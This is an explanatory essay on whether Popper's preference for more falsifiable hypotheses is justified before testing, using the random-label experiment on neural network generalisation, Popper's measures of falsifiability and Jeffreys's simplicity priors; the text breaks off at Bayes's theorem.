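# Whether greater falsifiability justifies preferring a hypothesis before it is tested

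## The rule and the dispute it is applied to

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who built his account of science around falsifiability, held that it comes in degrees, because one theory can rule out more observations than another. From this he drew the rule that, other things equal, scientists should prefer whichever of two untested theories rules out more.

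A program that sorts photographs into ten categories (cats, trucks, frogs and so on) can illustrate the rule. Suppose engineers can train it to match the correct labels of 50,000 photographs without a mistake. They then replace every correct label with one picked at random and train the program again from scratch. Before the second training run, a bold hypothesis would be that the program will never match all the random labels. A cautious one would be that, if it does match them all, it will take longer than it took with the correct ones.

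Any result that refutes the cautious hypothesis also refutes the bold one. A program that matches the random labels as quickly as the correct ones would refute both, while one that matches the random labels more slowly would refute only the bold hypothesis. The bold hypothesis is therefore more falsifiable, and by Popper's rule we should prefer it. That may seem odd, since the cautious hypothesis looks more likely to be true.

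### Popper's rule and two claims it resembles

The wording comes from Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934): "those theories should be given preference which can be most severely tested". Popper treats this as equivalent to favouring the theories with the most empirical content, his term for everything observable that a theory forbids. The reasoning is that a theory gives more information about the world the more observations it rules out, so one that forbids nearly everything and still survives comes close to singling out the world we live in.

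The qualification about testing is needed because Popper gives two grounds for choosing a theory: how severely it has been tested without failing, and how rigorously scientists can test it. If neither theory has been tested, they can be compared only on testability.

Popper compares methodological rules to the rules of chess in the chapter on method reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). They are conventions that people adopt to serve an aim, and logic alone does not require them. So no experiment could refute the preference rule outright. But we can ask whether scientists who follow it get what they want, and the answer probably depends on whether they believe the theory they prefer or only test it first.

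Two of Popper's better-known claims are easy to mistake for this rule. One is his criterion of demarcation, which counts a theory as scientific only if it is falsifiable at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his standard contrast. Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 could have contradicted it. According to Popper, Freud's psychoanalysis can explain a man who drowns a child (repression) just as well as a man who gives his life to save one (sublimation), so no behaviour could count against it.

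The demarcation criterion classifies theories as scientific or unscientific. Both hypotheses about the random labels count as scientific, so the criterion doesn't help in choosing between them. Popper calls the comparison of degrees of falsifiability "quite independent" of whether anyone can draw the line between science and non-science in an absolute sense. A reader can reject the demarcation criterion, as many philosophers do, and still find the preference rule sensible, or accept the criterion and reject the rule.

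The other claim concerns corroboration, Popper's word for a theory's record of surviving severe tests. Corroboration accumulates after testing begins, while the degree of falsifiability is fixed beforehand. It is not entirely clear how much this record should count in choosing a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Popper as holding that corroboration does not make a theory preferable to an unrefuted rival that has not been tested. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that scientists choose the theory that has survived the severest tests and is also the most rigorously testable.

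The success of famous theories cannot justify preferring more falsifiable hypotheses before they are tested. General relativity passed a very risky test in 1919, but that is no reason to favor another risky theory that has not yet been tested. A fair count would also have to include all the risky theories that failed.

### Training, test data and overfitting

The random-label example is part of a scientific dispute about why trained neural networks perform well on new data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In image classification, the input is the colour values of an image's pixels and the output is a score for each category. The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Each setting of the weights gives a function from images to labels, and the set of all these functions is the network's hypothesis class.

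Engineers train the network by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that searches for a good setting of the weights. They typically start from random weights, run a small batch of labelled images through the network and measure how far the scores are from the right answers. For every weight, they compute whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error, then shift all the weights a little in the direction that helps. They repeat this batch by batch, for many passes through the data.

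Researchers want a network to perform well on new images, since people already have the labels for the training images. They therefore hold back a further set of labelled images, the test data, and measure the network's errors on them. Generalisation means performance on data not used in training. A network that makes few errors on the training data but many on the test data has generalised badly.

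Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain overfitting with the example of a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. The shopper has already tasted a batch and plots each mango on a graph of colour against softness. If the shopper draws a straight line with the good mangoes mostly on one side, a few mangoes will end up on the wrong side, perhaps because a mango sometimes goes bad for reasons that neither colour nor softness reveals. A shopper who allows any curve can bend it around these exceptions and classify every tasted mango correctly. But the bends reflect accidents of that batch and are likely to cause mistakes on the next one.

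Arbitrary curves can fit every pattern of good and bad mangoes, but straight lines can fit only some. The capacity of a hypothesis class is how many different patterns of data it can fit. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees that, for a class of low capacity, the error in training will very probably be close to the error on new data, given enough training data drawn at random from the same source as the test data. This holds whatever the source is like. The guarantee does not cover classes of very high capacity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, this does not imply that such classes will do badly on new data, but statisticians had long treated a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign.

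Neural networks can predict well even when they have many more weights than training examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports results for a network with 1,649,402 weights trained on 50,000 images, about 33 weights per image. The network fitted the training images perfectly and then labelled more than 85 percent of the test images correctly.

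One natural solution to the puzzle was that, in practice, gradient descent might never reach most of the functions in the hypothesis class. The network's *effective* capacity would then be low despite its enormous number of weights, and the classical explanation would stand.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the procedure from the opening example. They trained standard networks twice each, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels, using the same architecture and training settings both times. Most of the work used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories.

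The table gives the percentage of images that each network labelled correctly when trained without any explicit safeguard against overfitting. Random guessing would label 10 percent correctly on CIFAR10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet.

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
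| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The small Inception network matched all 50,000 random labels, so the bold hypothesis was false. The cautious one held up, because training on random labels did take longer, though only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues write that intuition had suggested training would fail to converge or slow down substantially. Following the rule would have meant backing the false hypothesis if preferring a hypothesis means expecting it to be true, but running an informative experiment if it means testing that hypothesis first. One case is not enough to decide between these readings.

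The result undercuts the appeal to low effective capacity. If gradient descent could reach only a low-capacity set of functions, training error and test error would have to be close together for any labels, including random ones. Nobody can predict random labels, so the test error on CIFAR10 must be about 90 percent, and the training error would have to be nearly as high. Instead, it was zero or within one percent of zero. The functions that training can reach must therefore be varied enough to fit almost any labelling of those images.

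The networks could still fit the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs themselves with random noise. When they randomised only a fraction of the labels, the network fitted the whole training set however large the fraction, but its test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the fraction grew. Apparently the network learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest.

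They also examined the safeguards that engineers call regularisers, such as penalising large weights and adding randomly cropped copies of the training images. With both of these switched on, the small Inception network scored 89.05 percent on the test images, against 85.75 percent with both off. The improvement is real but far too small to explain why the network generalises. The one exception was AlexNet, which could not fit the random labels when the penalty on large weights was on, so a regulariser did limit what training could reach for at least that network.

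The experiment shows what the networks can fit. It rules out one explanation of why they do well on the true labels but doesn't provide another.

### The rival explanations

Ten years on, the question is still open. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, find little consensus about the answer, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the popular appeals to simplicity leave out the step that would explain why simple functions generalise. The main candidates are these:

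- Limited capacity: under some better measure than the classical ones, the networks turn out to be less flexible than they look.
- A measurable property of the solution: a trained network generalises when some quantity, such as the overall size of its weights, is low.
- The optimiser: among the many settings of the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent tends to end at those that generalise.
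- The volume of parameter space: functions that generalise occupy far more of the space of possible weight settings, so that almost any successful search lands on one.
- The structure of the data: real photographs have regularities that suit these networks, and data without such regularities would defeat them.

Some of these hypotheses may be compatible, since the optimiser and the structure of the data could easily both play a part. As stated, the hypotheses also differ a good deal in how much they rule out.

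### The learner and the theorist

Popper's rule could apply to this dispute at two levels. At the level of the learner, the hypothesis is the function that a network arrives at, a claim about the right label for every possible image. Training data cannot single out one such function, because many functions fit the data perfectly but label other images differently. The question is then whether a learning method does better if, before the test data arrive, it favours hypotheses that forbid more. "Hypotheses" here could mean whole hypothesis classes or single functions within a class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical guarantees concern only the class. Batterman and Woodward add that capacity is a much subtler notion than Popper's degrees of falsifiability, so the two may not match.

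At the level of the theorist, a researcher with limited time and computing power is choosing among the five explanations above. The question is whether the researcher should prefer the explanation that rules out more possible observations, and in what sense.

Both levels need examining, because an answer at one does not settle the other, as the random-label experiment shows. For the theorists, the experiment went much as Popper would have wished, because a claim about effective capacity had a definite consequence and the observation contradicted it. For the learner, the same experiment seems to count against Popper's rule, since networks that could match almost any labels, and so ruled out almost nothing in advance, generalised well on real photographs.

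If networks turned out to succeed because they favour restrictive functions, that would be a fact about networks and photographs. It would not give a researcher a reason to prefer the bolder of two untested theories about networks, just as the success of flexible networks does not give a reason to prefer the vaguer one.

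## What makes one hypothesis more falsifiable than another

To apply the preference rule, we need to know which of two theories forbids more, and we cannot find out by counting the events each one forbids. Popper notes that combining a forbidden event with any other event gives another forbidden event. For example, a theory that forbids Mars from being at a certain spot in the sky tonight also forbids Mars from being there while it rains in Vienna. Every theory that forbids anything therefore forbids infinitely many events, and these infinite classes all have the same cardinality, the mathematical measure of a set's size.

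### Comparing theories by what they forbid

Popper's first solution is to ask whether one class contains the other. A potential falsifier of a theory is a statement of a possible observation that would contradict the theory if scientists accepted it. Writing Fsb(x) for the degree of falsifiability of a statement x, he gives these definitions:

- Fsb(x) > Fsb(y) if the potential falsifiers of y are a proper subclass of those of x. Every observation that would refute y would then refute x as well, and some observation would refute x but not y.
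- Fsb(x) = Fsb(y) if x and y have exactly the same potential falsifiers.
- In all other cases x and y are non-comparable, which he writes Fsb(x) || Fsb(y).

The two hypotheses about random labels fit the first definition, with the bold one as x and the cautious one as y.

Popper assigns a falsifiability of 0 to tautologies, such as "it will rain here tomorrow or it will not", and to bare claims that something exists somewhere, at some time, because no observation could contradict them. A self-contradiction gets a 1 because it is incompatible with every observation. Empirical statements fall in between. The rule of preferring more falsifiable theories therefore only makes sense for consistent ones, since otherwise we would have to prefer a self-contradiction to every empirical theory.

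Popper denies that every theory has a place on a single scale of falsifiability from 0 to 1. Two of his examples are "all adult men are more than two feet high" and "all adult men are less than nine feet high". A man one foot high would refute only the first statement and a man ten feet high only the second, so neither statement's class of falsifiers contains the other's.

We could try to measure how much each statement excludes. In feet, the first excludes only heights from zero to two, while the second excludes every height from nine upwards, so the second seems to forbid more. But we could also record one divided by each man's height. On that scale, the first excludes every value from one half upwards, while the second excludes only values from zero to one ninth, so the order is reversed. We have no logical reason to prefer either scale. Popper concludes that any attempt to make all statements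 comparable must contain an arbitrary element.

Checking whether one theory follows from another is often easier than surveying everything they forbid. Popper therefore distinguishes empirical content, the class of a theory's potential falsifiers, from logical content, the class of all non-tautological statements that follow from it. If y follows from x but x does not follow from y, then x has more logical content and, if both statements are purely empirical, more empirical content too.

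The two can come apart when a theory has an untestable part. Suppose an astronomer adds to a law about planets the claim that a golden planet exists somewhere, at some time. The combined theory has more logical content than the law alone, but exactly the same potential falsifiers, so the preference rule gives the astronomer no credit for the addition. (A testable addition would count, even if it had nothing to do with planets.)

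### Four laws about orbits

Popper illustrates the subclass relation with four conceivable laws about heavenly bodies that move in closed orbits. The table shows which findings would refute each law. A circle counts here as an ellipse with equal axes.

| Law | Planet in an elongated ellipse | Planet in an egg-shaped orbit | Comet in an elongated ellipse | Comet in an egg-shaped orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
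| p: all heavenly bodies move in circles | refutes | refutes | refutes | refutes |
| q: all planets move in circles | refutes | refutes | – | – |
| r: all heavenly bodies move in ellipses | – | refutes | – | refutes |
| s: all planets move in ellipses | – | refutes | – | – |

Hypothesis s is the weakest of the four. Only a planet whose orbit is not an ellipse would refute it. If we narrow the shape from ellipses to circles, we get q, and planets in elongated ellipses become potential falsifiers too. Every potential falsifier of s is still one for q, because an orbit that is not an ellipse is not a circle either. Popper calls this an increase in precision.

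If we instead keep the ellipses and extend s from planets to all heavenly bodies, we get r, which is more universal than s. A comet in an egg-shaped orbit would falsify r but not s, and again everything that would falsify s would also falsify r. Making both changes gives p, which implies the other three laws. In symbols, Fsb(p) > Fsb(q) > Fsb(s) and Fsb(p) > Fsb(r) > Fsb(s).

The same analysis works for any law of the form "whatever is an A is a B". One law is more universal than another if its A covers everything that the other's A covers and more. It is more precise if its B is narrower. Increasing either universality or precision without reducing the other adds potential falsifiers. Popper can therefore derive the familiar demands that scientific laws be general and exact from the single demand for empirical content.

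Law q, "All planets move in circles", is more precise, while law r, "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses", is more universal. A planet in an elongated ellipse would refute only q, and a comet in an egg-shaped orbit would refute only r. Neither class of falsifiers contains the other, so the two laws' degrees of falsifiability are not comparable, written Fsb(q) || Fsb(r), and there is no logical rule for weighing precision against universality. Preferring the more falsifiable hypothesis therefore wouldn't help an astronomer choose between q and r before testing them, at least when falsifiability is compared this way.

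### Counting the observations needed for a refutation

The subclass relation also doesn't reflect how many measurements it takes to refute a theory, which Popper thinks obviously matters. His second measure, the dimension of a theory, is meant to reflect that number.

Three or fewer recorded positions of a planet cannot refute the claim that its orbit is a circle, because a circle runs through any three points that do not lie on a straight line. A fourth position can refute the claim if it lies off that circle. Popper therefore gives the circle hypothesis a dimension of three. In general, a theory has dimension d if it is compatible with any d observations but some set of d + 1 observations would contradict it. A theory with a lower dimension is more falsifiable because it can be refuted with fewer observations.

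To give a theory a dimension, we have to know what counts as one observation, and ordinary statements do not divide into natural units. "There is a glass of water here" could count as one observation or as two (there is a glass of fluid here, and there is water here). Popper sees no natural end to such splitting. He therefore fixes a template, such as "at time x the planet y was in position z", and counts each way of filling it in as one observation. He calls the resulting set of statements a field of application, and a theory has a dimension only relative to such a field.

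The dimension of a curve is usually its number of free parameters. A circle has three (two for the position of its centre and one for its radius). Popper gives a straight line a dimension of two, a parabola four and an ellipse five. He can then use dimension to compare hypotheses that the subclass relation leaves unranked. No circle is a parabola, so the hypothesis that a body moves in a circle and the hypothesis that it moves in a parabola share some falsifiers, but each also has falsifiers that the other lacks. The circle hypothesis is more falsifiable by dimension, because four positions could refute it, while refuting the parabola hypothesis takes five.

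Taken literally, though, the definition does not give these numbers. Three positions in a straight line already rule out a circle, a parabola and an ellipse, so all three shapes would have a dimension of two, the same as a straight line. Popper's figures are right only if we exclude such special arrangements of points, and he does call his formal definition provisional. The exact wording matters more when we compare Popper's dimension with the VC dimension, a similar-looking measure of capacity in learning theory, as Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) do in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*.

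Popper holds that the two measures can never rank hypotheses in opposite orders. At most, dimension gives a tie where the subclass relation gives a ranking, and then he uses the subclass relation because it is more sensitive. For example, the laws p and q tie on dimension because four positions of a planet could refute either of them, but p ranks as more falsifiable because it also covers comets.

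Dimension does not really settle whether q ("all planets move in circles") or r ("all heavenly bodies move in ellipses") is more falsifiable. If the field consists of positions of planets, four observations could refute q, while r needs six, so q is more falsifiable. If it consists of positions of comets, six observations could still refute r but no number could refute q, so r is more falsifiable. Popper seems to have accepted this sort of dependence on the field, since in a 1972 note he describes testability as relative to the set of problems under discussion.

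### Simplicity as falsifiability

We can draw infinitely many curves through any finite set of data points, and scientists tend to choose the simplest. Philosophers had found it hard to explain what "simplest" means or why it should count in a theory's favour. Moritz Schlick, for instance, thought the preference was partly practical and partly aesthetic. Popper suggests that we can answer all of philosophers' questions about simplicity if we equate it with degree of falsifiability. A linear law relating two quantities is then simpler than a quadratic one because three measurements can refute it, whereas the quadratic law needs four. He values simple statements "because they tell us more" and because we can test them better.

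Removing a free parameter does not always make a hypothesis simpler. The circles that pass through one given point form a family with only two free parameters, as straight lines do, but they do not seem any simpler than other circles. Popper separates two ways of removing a parameter. We can restrict the shape of the curve, as when we go from ellipses to circles, or require the curve to pass through a particular point. A requirement of the second kind usually just records a fact about the case at hand, so it does not make the law simpler.

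The number of parameters also depends on what the curve represents. Popper counts five for a logarithmic curve treated as a shape that could lie anywhere on the page at any size. If the curve instead represents a law relating air pressure to height above sea level, it may have only one, because nobody would think of rotating the graph or swapping its axes.

Popper applies the idea to Euclidean geometry, which everyone in the debates over relativity agreed was simpler than its rivals. If we identify straight lines with rays of light, Euclidean geometry requires the angles of every triangle to add up to 180 degrees, and any significant deviation would refute it. For a given curvature, the rival geometry of Bolyai and Lobachevsky is compatible with any single sum below 180 degrees, because the sum depends on the triangle's size. To refute that geometry, surveyors would have to measure the triangle's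 size as well as its angles.

The popularity of simple theories is evidence for the preference rule only if scientists choose them for their testability. Scientists may instead choose them because they are easier to calculate with, or because they expect them to be true. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already proposed measuring simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters. They took simpler laws to be more probable, whereas Popper took them to be less probable. Popper also says that he attaches no importance to the word "simplicity".

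### Theories that only assign probabilities

Many scientific theories do not strictly forbid anything. For example, a thousand heads in a row would persuade almost anyone to give up the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but would not contradict it, because the hypothesis gives such a run a tiny but nonzero probability. No finite number of tosses can refute the hypothesis, so Popper says that its dimension is infinite. By his definitions it has no empirical content, and the preference rule would rank it no higher than a tautology.

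Popper admits that this must look like "a fatal blow to my basic ideas on method", since physicists use such hypotheses with great success and usually know when to abandon one. He answers by adding a rule of method that forbids explaining a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents.

Under Popper's rule, a probability hypothesis forbids systematic deviations from its predictions that experimenters can reproduce at will. It still permits an isolated freak result, because nobody could repeat the result to check that it was not a mistake. To show why scientists need this rule, Popper imagines someone who explains gravity by chance. If particles move at random for long enough, they will almost certainly all move as the law of gravity requires for some period, and we might be living in that period. Without the rule, anyone could explain any regularity in this way.

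We must then decide how improbable a deviation has to be before we treat it as forbidden. Popper replies that the exact threshold hardly matters in very large samples. In a million tosses of a fair coin, for example, the share of heads will lie within about 0.13 percentage points of 50 percent in 99 out of 100 such series. Making the threshold ten thousand times stricter, so that we are wrong only once in a million series, widens the margin to only about 0.24 points. For the pressure of a gas, which depends on far more than a million molecules, the margin is smaller than the error of the measuring instruments.

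In smaller samples the choice of threshold does matter. Popper writes in a later note that deciding how close an approximation must be is one of the main problems of mathematical statistics. So how falsifiable a statistical hypothesis is depends partly on a convention. Once scientists have agreed on a threshold and a sample size, they can again use the subclass relation to compare hypotheses. Any sample that refutes the hypothesis that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 would then also refute the hypothesis that it is exactly 0.5, but some samples would refute only the exact hypothesis.

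Vignero and Wenmackers (2021) argue in *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness* that some probabilistic theories need no such convention. They adapt an example about three stock-market pundits. The first predicts the value of an index a year from now with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The second, who is less confident, predicts the same value with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The third says only that the market will fluctuate.

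If the two numerical predictions are bell curves, which give every value some probability, no result can refute either one. But each pundit might instead spread the probability evenly over an interval and give zero probability to everything outside it. Assuming that the index can take only finitely many values, any value outside the interval would then refute the prediction outright. A completely flat market would also refute the claim that the market will fluctuate, yet nobody would call that claim risky, so whether a theory can be conclusively refuted is evidently a different matter from how risky it is.

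Vignero and Wenmackers identify two components of risk. The first is informativeness. A theory is more informative when it predicts a narrower range of outcomes. The second is conceptual novelty, the prediction of phenomena that have no counterpart in earlier theories. They set novelty aside because it is hard to formalise. They also stress that informativeness differs from improbability. A scientist may consider one of two equally informative hypotheses less probable, but it would be irrational to pursue that hypothesis because it is less probable.

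Vignero and Wenmackers argue that the degree of falsifiability should depend on which experiments are available. Suppose a bag holds three marbles, either two black and one white or two white and one black. If we may only draw one marble at a time and must put it back, no series of draws can refute either hypothesis. Emptying the bag would settle the question at once. Each hypothesis was falsifiable all along by Popper's definitions, because emptying the bag is a possible observation, but on Vignero and Wenmackers' view it becomes more falsifiable when we are allowed to empty the bag. Their view reflects what scientists can do, but it merges the logical comparison with practical testability, meaning whether anyone has the means to carry out the test.

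The paper tentatively measures the severity of a test by how much we should expect it to count against the hypothesis. The boldness of a hypothesis could then be the severity of the hardest test in some set of possible experiments. The paper requires any full measure to account for both the outcomes the theory distinguishes and those the experiments can distinguish. It does not work out such a measure, so it gives conditions that a ranking must meet without providing one.

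They do roughly order theories into four classes, and falsifiability is supposed to fall from Class I to Class IV. Class I theories are deterministic and complete. Class II theories give a probability to every outcome, Class III theories leave some probabilities open, and Class IV theories allow outcomes that they do not list.

I would not lean on this ordering too heavily.

Vignero and Wenmackers place incomplete theories of the form "all Fs are Gs" in Class III, and Popper's four orbit laws have that form. The laws would then rank below the hypothesis that a coin is fair, which is in Class II. Yet a few observations could refute any of the laws, while no number of tosses could strictly refute the coin hypothesis. The classes mostly track how completely a theory describes the possible outcomes, which is only part of what makes a theory falsifiable.

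### Theories that contradict each other

The preference rule is meant to help scientists choose between rival theories, which often contradict each other. But the subclass relation can never rank two consistent theories whose predictions contradict each other. Take two consistent theories, x and y, and suppose that every observation that would refute y would also refute x. Then y permits any course of events that x permits. Since x is consistent, it permits at least one, so both theories could be true of the same observations, and their predictions do not contradict each other.

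In the orbit example, the subclass relation ranks the circle and ellipse hypotheses, which look like rivals, only because circles count as ellipses. If an astronomer claims that all planets move in ellipses that are *not* circles, the two hypotheses contradict each other and the relation no longer ranks them.

Popper replies in an appendix that he added to the English edition. We can divide the plane into a grid of small squares and count the arrangements of occupied squares that each hypothesis permits. On any sufficiently fine grid, the circle hypothesis permits fewer arrangements than the hypothesis of non-circular ellipses, so it has more content.

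Popper also extends the comparison to cases where one theory entails only an approximation of another. Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it entails a close approximation of them and covers much more, so he counts it as more testable.

Both methods need common ground between the theories, such as a shared board or a shared set of results. Popper wrote in 1972 that we can compare the testability of theories only if at least some of the problems they are meant to solve coincide. The rival explanations of generalisation address the same problem, but this is not enough to rank them. One is that networks generalise because of which settings gradient descent finds among those that fit the training data. Another is that almost any successful search would find a setting that generalises.

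Suppose researchers drew weights at random until they found networks that fitted the training data. Poor performance by these networks on new images would count against only the claim about volume, while performance as good as that of networks trained in the usual way would count against only the claim about gradient descent. Neither claim's potential falsifiers therefore include all of the other's, and neither claim, as stated, specifies a family of curves whose parameters we could count.

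The rule can still rank versions of a single explanation. The claim that gradient descent in all image-classifying networks favours settings that generalise is more falsifiable than the same claim about one type of network, just as a law about all heavenly bodies is more falsifiable than the same law about planets. A researcher could use the rule to decide how boldly to state an explanation, but would often need another reason to choose that explanation over its rivals.

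## Whether a more falsifiable hypothesis is more credible

If "prefer" means "believe more", greater falsifiability does not justify preferring a hypothesis before it is tested, as the random-label example shows. Before the second training run, a researcher might give a probability of 0.6 to the program never matching all the random labels, 0.3 to its matching them more slowly than the correct ones, and 0.1 to its matching them at least as quickly. The bold hypothesis, that the program will never match them, holds only in the first case, so its probability is 0.6. The cautious one, that any match will take longer than with the correct labels, holds in the first two cases, so its probability is 0.9. Whatever probabilities the researcher gives the three cases, the bold hypothesis cannot be more probable than the cautious one.

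### The price of forbidding more

The same reasoning applies whenever one hypothesis entails another. If x entails y, then y is true whenever x is, and perhaps in other cases too, so P(y) = P(x) + P(y and not x). The last term cannot be negative, so P(x) ≤ P(y). When Popper's subclass relation ranks one purely empirical theory as more falsifiable than another, the first entails the second, so it cannot be more probable.

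Evidence cannot make the bold hypothesis more probable than the cautious one, because the inequality also holds for probabilities that take the evidence into account. If the program trained for a month without matching the labels, the researcher would become more confident in the bold hypothesis, but the cautious one would still be at least as probable.

Popper accepts all this. He calls the probability that a statement has by virtue of its form alone its logical probability, and he says it falls as falsifiability rises. Anyone who valued high probability above all else would therefore do best to say nothing or to state only tautologies. He mentions palmists and soothsayers, whose predictions are so cautious that they are very likely to come true. He concludes that scientists have to choose between high probability and content, and that they have always chosen content, provided the theory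 stood up well to its tests.

That conclusion does not follow from the inequality, which shows only that, for a nested pair, a higher probability cannot be the reason for preferring the theory that forbids more. A scientist who wants more than safe statements may still care whether a theory is probable, just as a buyer who does not always choose the cheapest car may still care about the price.

Popper also distinguishes how probable a hypothesis is from how much a piece of evidence supports it. Suppose we learn only that a die has landed on an even number. The probability of "six" rises from 1/6 to 1/3, while the probability of "not six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable. Similarly, a test can greatly raise the probability of a bold hypothesis and still leave it less credible than a rival whose probability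 did not rise.

### Jeffreys's case for simple laws

Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, by contrast, gave laws with fewer adjustable parameters a higher prior probability, the probability assigned to a hypothesis before the test in question. Popper counts these laws as more falsifiable, so Jeffreys in effect treated the more falsifiable law as more credible.

*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) explains what led Harold Jeffreys to assign simpler laws a higher prior probability. (William Jefferys, an astronomer, is a different person.) Suppose we drop a weight and record its position s at several times t. Galileo's law is s = a + ut + ½gt², with three adjustable parameters. We could add terms in t³, t⁴ and so on. Each new term lets us fit the data at least as well as before, and with n measurements a polynomial of degree n − 1 fits them all exactly. Yet physicists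 stop at the quadratic law, and no student of physics even considers a sixth-degree one, so fit can't be all that matters to them. Jeffreys explained this by proposing that physicists regard the simple law as more probable from the outset.

He and Wrinch also had a mathematical reason for treating laws unequally. If infinitely many laws exclude one another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so they cannot all have the same positive probability. But they can all have positive probabilities if we put them in a sequence and give the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed ordering the sequence by simplicity.

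Popper objects that treating simpler laws as more probable, as Jeffreys does, contradicts the probability calculus. Galileo's quadratic law is the special case of the cubic law in which the cubic coefficient b is zero, so whatever satisfies the quadratic law also satisfies the cubic one, and the quadratic law cannot be more probable. Jeffreys acknowledged that a special case has the lower probability, but Popper complains that Jeffreys never showed how to reconcile this with his preference for simple laws.

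The philosopher Colin Howson answered on Jeffreys's behalf that we can define the rivals so that they exclude each other. If the cubic hypothesis requires that b is not zero, neither hypothesis entails the other, and we can give the quadratic law a probability of 0.5 and the strictly cubic one 0.3. The weaker claim that the law is at most cubic then has a probability of 0.8, which is higher than either, as the probability calculus requires.

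Popper's grid comparison of circles with non-circular ellipses involves mutually exclusive hypotheses. He infers that the non-circular ellipses are more probable because they permit more arrangements. This follows only if every arrangement on the grid is equally probable, which the probability calculus does not require and Jeffreys had no reason to grant. Popper's claim of a contradiction therefore holds for nested laws but fails for rivals that exclude each other.

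His stronger objection is that counting parameters does not tell us how to share probability among the infinitely many laws with the same number of parameters, such as y = ax, y = ax², y = ax³ and so on. Jeffreys admitted that he did not know whether anyone would ever state his postulate precisely enough to give every law an exact prior. Jefferys and Berger add that the postulate seems to beg the question, since it assumes that simple laws deserve more credence without explaining why. Nor does the requirement that the priors have a convergent sum justify favouring simple laws, because we could put a cubic law first in the sequence and Galileo's second without breaking any rule of probability.

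When rival hypotheses exclude each other, the more falsifiable one can be more credible, but a scientist would need a reason beyond its falsifiability to think so, such as past success with simple laws in the same field.

### Whether universal laws have any probability at all

More radically, Popper claims that in an infinite universe every universal law has a probability of zero, both before and after testing. If so, there is little point in asking which of two laws is more probable.

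The law that all swans are white can be treated as an endless list of claims: the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. If each claim has a probability of 0.99 and the claims are independent, so that learning the colour of one swan does not change the probability that the next is white, then the probability that the first thousand swans are all white is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. As the number of swans grows without limit, this probability goes to zero. No finite body of evidence can then raise the law's probability, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior, and any multiple of zero is zero.

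The argument depends on treating each swan's color as independent of the others'. Popper defends this on the ground that any link between one swan and the next would be a factual assumption, which has no place in pure logic. But independence is hardly neutral, because someone who assumed it would be no more confident that the next swan will be white after seeing a million white swans than after seeing none. Popper accepts this consequence because he agrees with David Hume that past instances give no reason, not even a probable one, to expect anything about unobserved cases.

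He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume independence. If every possible proportion of white swans in a sample of n swans is equally probable, the chance that all n are white is 1/(n + 1), which again goes to zero as n grows.

We can avoid both results by giving the law itself some probability at the start. Suppose we give 0.1 to the law that all swans are white and spread the other 0.9 evenly over the possible proportions of white swans. The probability that the first 99 swans are all white is then 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109. If we see 99 white swans, the probability of the law rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. This starting point is consistent with the probability calculus, but Popper could fairly reply that logic gives no reason to choose it and that starting with zero is also consistent.

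Popper tries to block this reply using a result of Jeffreys's. Jeffreys showed that if a law has a positive prior and keeps passing tests whose results follow from it, the probability that it will pass the next one must approach 1, since otherwise the law's own probability would eventually exceed 1. Popper argues that for any run of coin tosses we can construct two laws that both fit the whole run and predict opposite results for the next toss. Both results would then have a probability close to 1, which is impossible.

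This overlooks how long a run of successes each law needs. One law can switch its prediction at the hundredth toss, another at the thousandth, another at the millionth, and so on. At most one of them is true, so their priors must shrink towards zero. A law with a tiny prior needs a very long run before Jeffreys's result has any force, and it may well reach its switch before then, so the contradiction does not follow.

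Popper thinks we can learn from testing a law even if its probability is zero, because a result corroborates the law if the result is more probable given the law than it would be otherwise. He also ranks laws that all have a probability of zero. "All planets move in circles" ranks as less probable than "all planets move in ellipses" because it entails the second law but is not entailed by it. So even if every law has a probability of zero, the more falsifiable law is not the more credible one.

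The argument also matters less for a claim about a single training run, such as whether one neural network will fit 50,000 random labels, than for a claim about all networks that anyone will ever train, which is much closer to Popper's universal laws.

### What a successful prediction earns

A hypothesis that forbids more does have an advantage once it has passed a test. Bayes's theorem, which the English clergyman Thomas Bayes proved in the eighteenth century, tells us how large it is. For two hypotheses x and y and a result e, we can write it as

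P(x | e) / P(y | e) = [P(x) / P(y)] × [P(e | x) / P(e | y)]

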